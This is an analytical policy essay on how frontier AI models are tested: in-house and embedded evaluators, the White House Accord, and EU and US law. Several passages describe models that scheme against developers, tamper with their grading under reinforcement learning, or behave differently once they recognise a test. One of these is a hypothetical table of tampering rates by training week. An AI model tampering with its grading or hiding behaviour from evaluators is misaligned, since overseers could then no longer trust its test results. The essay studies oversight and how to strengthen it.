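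A single failure is limited evidence against a company's rule for sorting minor updates from major ones, because even a good rule will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI, for example, misjudged its sycophantic GPT-4o update as minor. To evaluate its rule, researchers would need to know how many other updates OpenAI had classed as minor and how many of those caused trouble.

They would also need to know each test's planned and actual length, who changed the end date, and what the testers still wanted to try. Executives who shortened a test the day after a rival announced a launch were probably responding to competition, while those who shortened one the day after the red team reported a serious flaw probably wanted to avoid further findings.

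## Who should test, and whether rules can secure the time

A company that runs its own tests decides how long they last and what the public learns about them, so it can cut them short without anyone outside noticing. Some critics want testers whom the company doesn't control. Others want a legal duty to test, or a fixed period in which testing must happen. By late 2026 outsiders were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly on the companies' terms, but none of the main AI laws set a minimum length for a test.

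### Four kinds of tester

| | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The most, from the first training run onwards | The company sets its pay, deadline and budget | Can see everything the company allows its staff to see | The company decides |
| Contracted external tester | Usually a near-final version, for days or weeks | The company chooses the tester and often pays | A contract limits what the tester sees and repeats | Depends on the contract |
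| Embedded evaluator | Internal models and records, and sometimes staff | The company agrees to the arrangement and can end it | Sees confidential material, often on company equipment | Publishes its own conclusions, but the company can remove some evidence |
| Government institute | Models before release, usually by agreement | No product to sell, but answers to politicians | Can bring in classified knowledge | The government decides |

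The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal testing but not replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute, because outsiders can't retrain the model and would take months to learn what its engineers already know. The forum also accepts that outsiders bring independence and specialised skills, and are especially useful where the company lacks classified information.

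Government institutes are independent of the companies whose models they test, but not of the government. The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). A government that wants its country's companies to win has a reason to test them leniently. It can also withhold results, as NIST did with its red-team report of January 2025.

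Being independent doesn't guarantee a tester enough time either. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the US centre, Apollo Research and METR as testers that lack the time and access for rigorous work. Testers who have only a few days mostly run tests they already have, whereas a longer period lets them design tests for the particular model and rerun any that broke.

Both sides also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions from the developer, while the developer wants to protect its model. If the questions leak, the developer could train on them, even by accident, making the next score meaningless. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators should be able to examine a model's internals, and discuss safeguards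 that would let them do so remotely without exposing either side's data. Security is therefore a better reason to control how outsiders get access than to refuse it.

### Why the final checkpoint comes too late

Apollo Research, which specialises in models that might secretly work against their developers, wants outsiders to assess the training as well as the finished model, partly because training can reward the wrong thing. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning progresses. A tester who sees only the finished model may find the bad behaviour but can't tell which stage of training produced it.

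A model that can tell it is being tested may also not show the behaviour, which is why Apollo Research (2026) asks for access to models' internals.

| Week of training | Tampers with its grading | Remarks that this may be a test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% |
| 6 | 8% | 15% |
| 8 | 0% | 60% |

Someone who tests only the week 8 version will report that the model never tampers, while someone who has all four rows will want to know what happened after week 6. Later training may have removed the habit, or the model may have learned to stop tampering when a situation looks like a test. The percentages show the tester where to look but not which explanation is right. The training records or the model's internals might show that.

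Timing matters as well, because staff may already be using the model, as they were with GPT-5.5 before its outside tests finished.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. But it argues that spotting a scheming model takes skills that don't help a company build or sell products, so a specialist group could develop them once and use them at several companies. The group could review confidential material and publish only its conclusion. This arrangement works only if many developers take part. Apollo would presumably get some of the work, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much is needed.

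The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed that developers test a model at intervals throughout its life, with particular events as triggers. A developer would test when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when a released model gets new tools or a major update, and when outside research lets users get more out of the same model.

Early testing is one of the few remedies that make it easier for a company to act on bad news. Training can continue in the meantime, because testers can work on a copy of a checkpoint. One objection is that early results go out of date, but developers can repeat the important tests on the final version. The other is that more people see the company's most valuable secrets, which is a real risk that grows with every outside team.

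### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, keep strong internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce the agreement. Trump said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

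The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

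Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of these deadlines governs how long anyone tests a model, so a company could meet them all and still give its red team only two days. They also don't cover what happens if the auditor finds something alarming in the week of a launch.

The accord also leaves open who may assess. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't define independence, the assessor's qualifications or what counts as a conflict of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review and give it a narrow task, another could invite a hostile expert to examine everything, and both would have kept their promise. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the gap is real.

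An audit can also be thorough without finding a new failure, because it may mostly check paperwork. An auditor might confirm that a company has a red team, that the team has a written procedure and that someone signed the report, without anyone attempting a jailbreak.

But paperwork can affect incentives if it ends up in court. A director who received a report about a weak safeguard can't later claim ignorance of it. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims increase the share of the harm a company expects to bear. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the risks is to have robust liability and regulation and to end the race between developers.

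### What Anthropic's evaluators may say

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further than the accord by committing the company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators were to check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models.

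Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received workspace, company equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. It can't veto publication of their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). That is an improvement on the terms of METR's review of the August risk report, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether.

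The limits became clear within three weeks. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removals and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

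Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could well use such details. But readers still can't check how the evidence supports the conclusion, and have to trust METR's account instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

Removals haven't always mattered so much. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Confidentiality probably harms readers most when it covers how a company trains its models, which is also what Apollo and METR most want to examine.

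### What OpenAI's evaluators may say

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access, as Amodei had. Ten days later the company published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

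| Assessor | What it will study | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to help monitor and correct training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what its tests and monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
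| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, with its own report |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the conditions of its assessment pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on each request for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

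The most important term is that Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one of them. If the worst behaviour it finds is in a model that OpenAI's staff are using now, the board's committee will learn of it but the public won't. The published findings will therefore omit internal use, the stage of a model's life that most needs outside scrutiny after the summer's incidents.

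Apollo faces a different restriction, whose terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a manager ended a test early to meet a launch date. If no document records the reason, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and Apollo can then report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

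Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none had access to its internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't pre-approved. Von Arx argued that such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

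The critics are right that this isn't what Altman promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met its obligations under the accord, and notes that its announcement cited those obligations but not Altman's pledge. He also welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible. Both judgements seem fair. Transluce expects a second assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI meant the pilot as a first step.

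### Too close to be a check

Another objection would remain even if evaluators got everything they asked for. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job, too close to the company, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to step aside if it were bound by the rules for accountants.

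METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report, in October, counts against part of this because it was openly critical. But some pressures don't show in any one report. An organisation whose work depends on being invited back has a reason to limit its criticism, and a company can favour evaluators it finds easy to work with.

The comparison with banks is the weak point in Amodei's proposal. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and they can use legal powers if it ignores them, whereas METR can only publish a criticism and leave.

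Money creates a further problem. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace. This arrangement protects Transluce's independence but limits how much it can do, because someone else has to pay its staff. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI's engineers, but the public should count it as help with safety rather than as a check on the company.

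A public body could collect a fee from every large developer and assign evaluators to them. Because companies wouldn't choose their own evaluators, the evaluators could be blunt without losing future work. But the body could also come to serve the industry or politicians, and few people are qualified to do the evaluations. Access to models alone won't make up for that shortage. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

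### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty to red-team. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

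Article 55 gives no number of days, but the code of practice that accompanies the act calls for giving evaluators adequate time and suggests 20 business days for most evaluations. That is longer than the two to three weeks OpenAI gave the best-treated outside tester of GPT-5.5. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the act.

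California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also summarise the risks from internal use for the state. The act doesn't require an external red team or a minimum testing period, so a company can comply by reporting truthfully that no outsider tested the model.

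Its strongest feature is that it makes breaking a published promise an offence, with a penalty of up to $1 million. A company can still weaken its promise if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The penalty may also discourage ambitious promises, because a vague framework is harder to break. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

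The US has no comparable federal law. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), a blog post, describes a later order that provides for voluntary review up to 30 days before release and directs the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball, so the accord fills the gap for now.

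The size of a penalty largely determines whether a rule changes a decision. The invented company that rejected a two-week delay would have been $20 million worse off for waiting. It loses $1 million in half a day of delay, so a fine of that size wouldn't change its decision even if the fine were certain. If it had a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million, and a 3.4% chance of paying it would be enough to make waiting the better choice. But that assumes the rule clearly required the two weeks. A company that tested for three days and documented it well could argue that it had met Article 55, and a regulator would have to show that three days was inadequate for that model.

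### Protection for independent researchers

Some of the most useful testers have no agreement with the developer. They find faults in released products. For example, researchers got ChatGPT to output some of its training data. Terms of use typically forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a developer can close a researcher's account for doing the same work as its own red team.

American law offers such researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. Companies can still sue, and because the policy concerns security flaws, someone who tests a chatbot for flattery or racial bias can be less sure of its protection. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI, partly because the researchers' main obstacles were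 the companies' own terms and account bans, which copyright law doesn't control. California's act protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers.

A legal safe harbour would bar companies from suing or banning researchers who follow set rules. An attacker could claim to be doing research, but the rules can deal with much of this risk by requiring researchers to avoid harm to users, keep no private data and report what they find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how reporting might work, treating security weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, separately from flaws in a model's behaviour. Developers get advance warning of the security weaknesses because criminals could use them. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators, requires the group's members to have a published policy of this kind for their independent evaluations.

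A safe harbour hardly delays a developer, and it gives the developer a reason to test earlier. If more outsiders can look for faults after launch and publish them, the developer is less likely to get away with a fault it missed or ignored. The effect is weaker for models the developer keeps to itself, because independent researchers can't access them.

### A waiting period before internal use

A law could instead require a fixed period, say 14 days, between when a model is ready and when the developer's staff can use it widely. During that time, a small group would test it in isolation. This would address internal use directly. It would also change the incentive in a way a voluntary promise can't, because it would make rivals wait too, and the invented company gained from waiting if its rivals did the same.

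The rule would do little if the company left the model idle for two weeks. Managers who can't launch sooner have less reason to hurry their testers, but the wait gives them no reason to hire more. The rule would also need to require that outside evaluators have access throughout the waiting period, and to let someone extend it if the evaluators find a serious problem.

It is also hard to say when the 14 days should start, because developers constantly save checkpoints and keep improving them. If every change restarts the 14 days, staff may never get a current model. If only major changes count, companies will have a reason to call changes minor, as OpenAI did in good faith with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. A measurable trigger, such as the amount of extra training or a jump in benchmark scores, would be harder to dispute, though companies could train up to just below it.

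The delay would also slow the developer's own research. If a developer produces a new internal model every six weeks, a two-week wait means that its researchers spend a third of their time with the previous one. The more a new model speeds up their work, the more progress they lose by waiting, and the greater the advantage of a developer in a country without the rule. Security fixes would need an exemption. Any fixed period is also bound to be too long for some models, such as a small update to a translation tool. Yet two weeks of isolation might be too short for a model that can break into other companies' computers, especially if the fault appears only when hundreds of agents work together for days.
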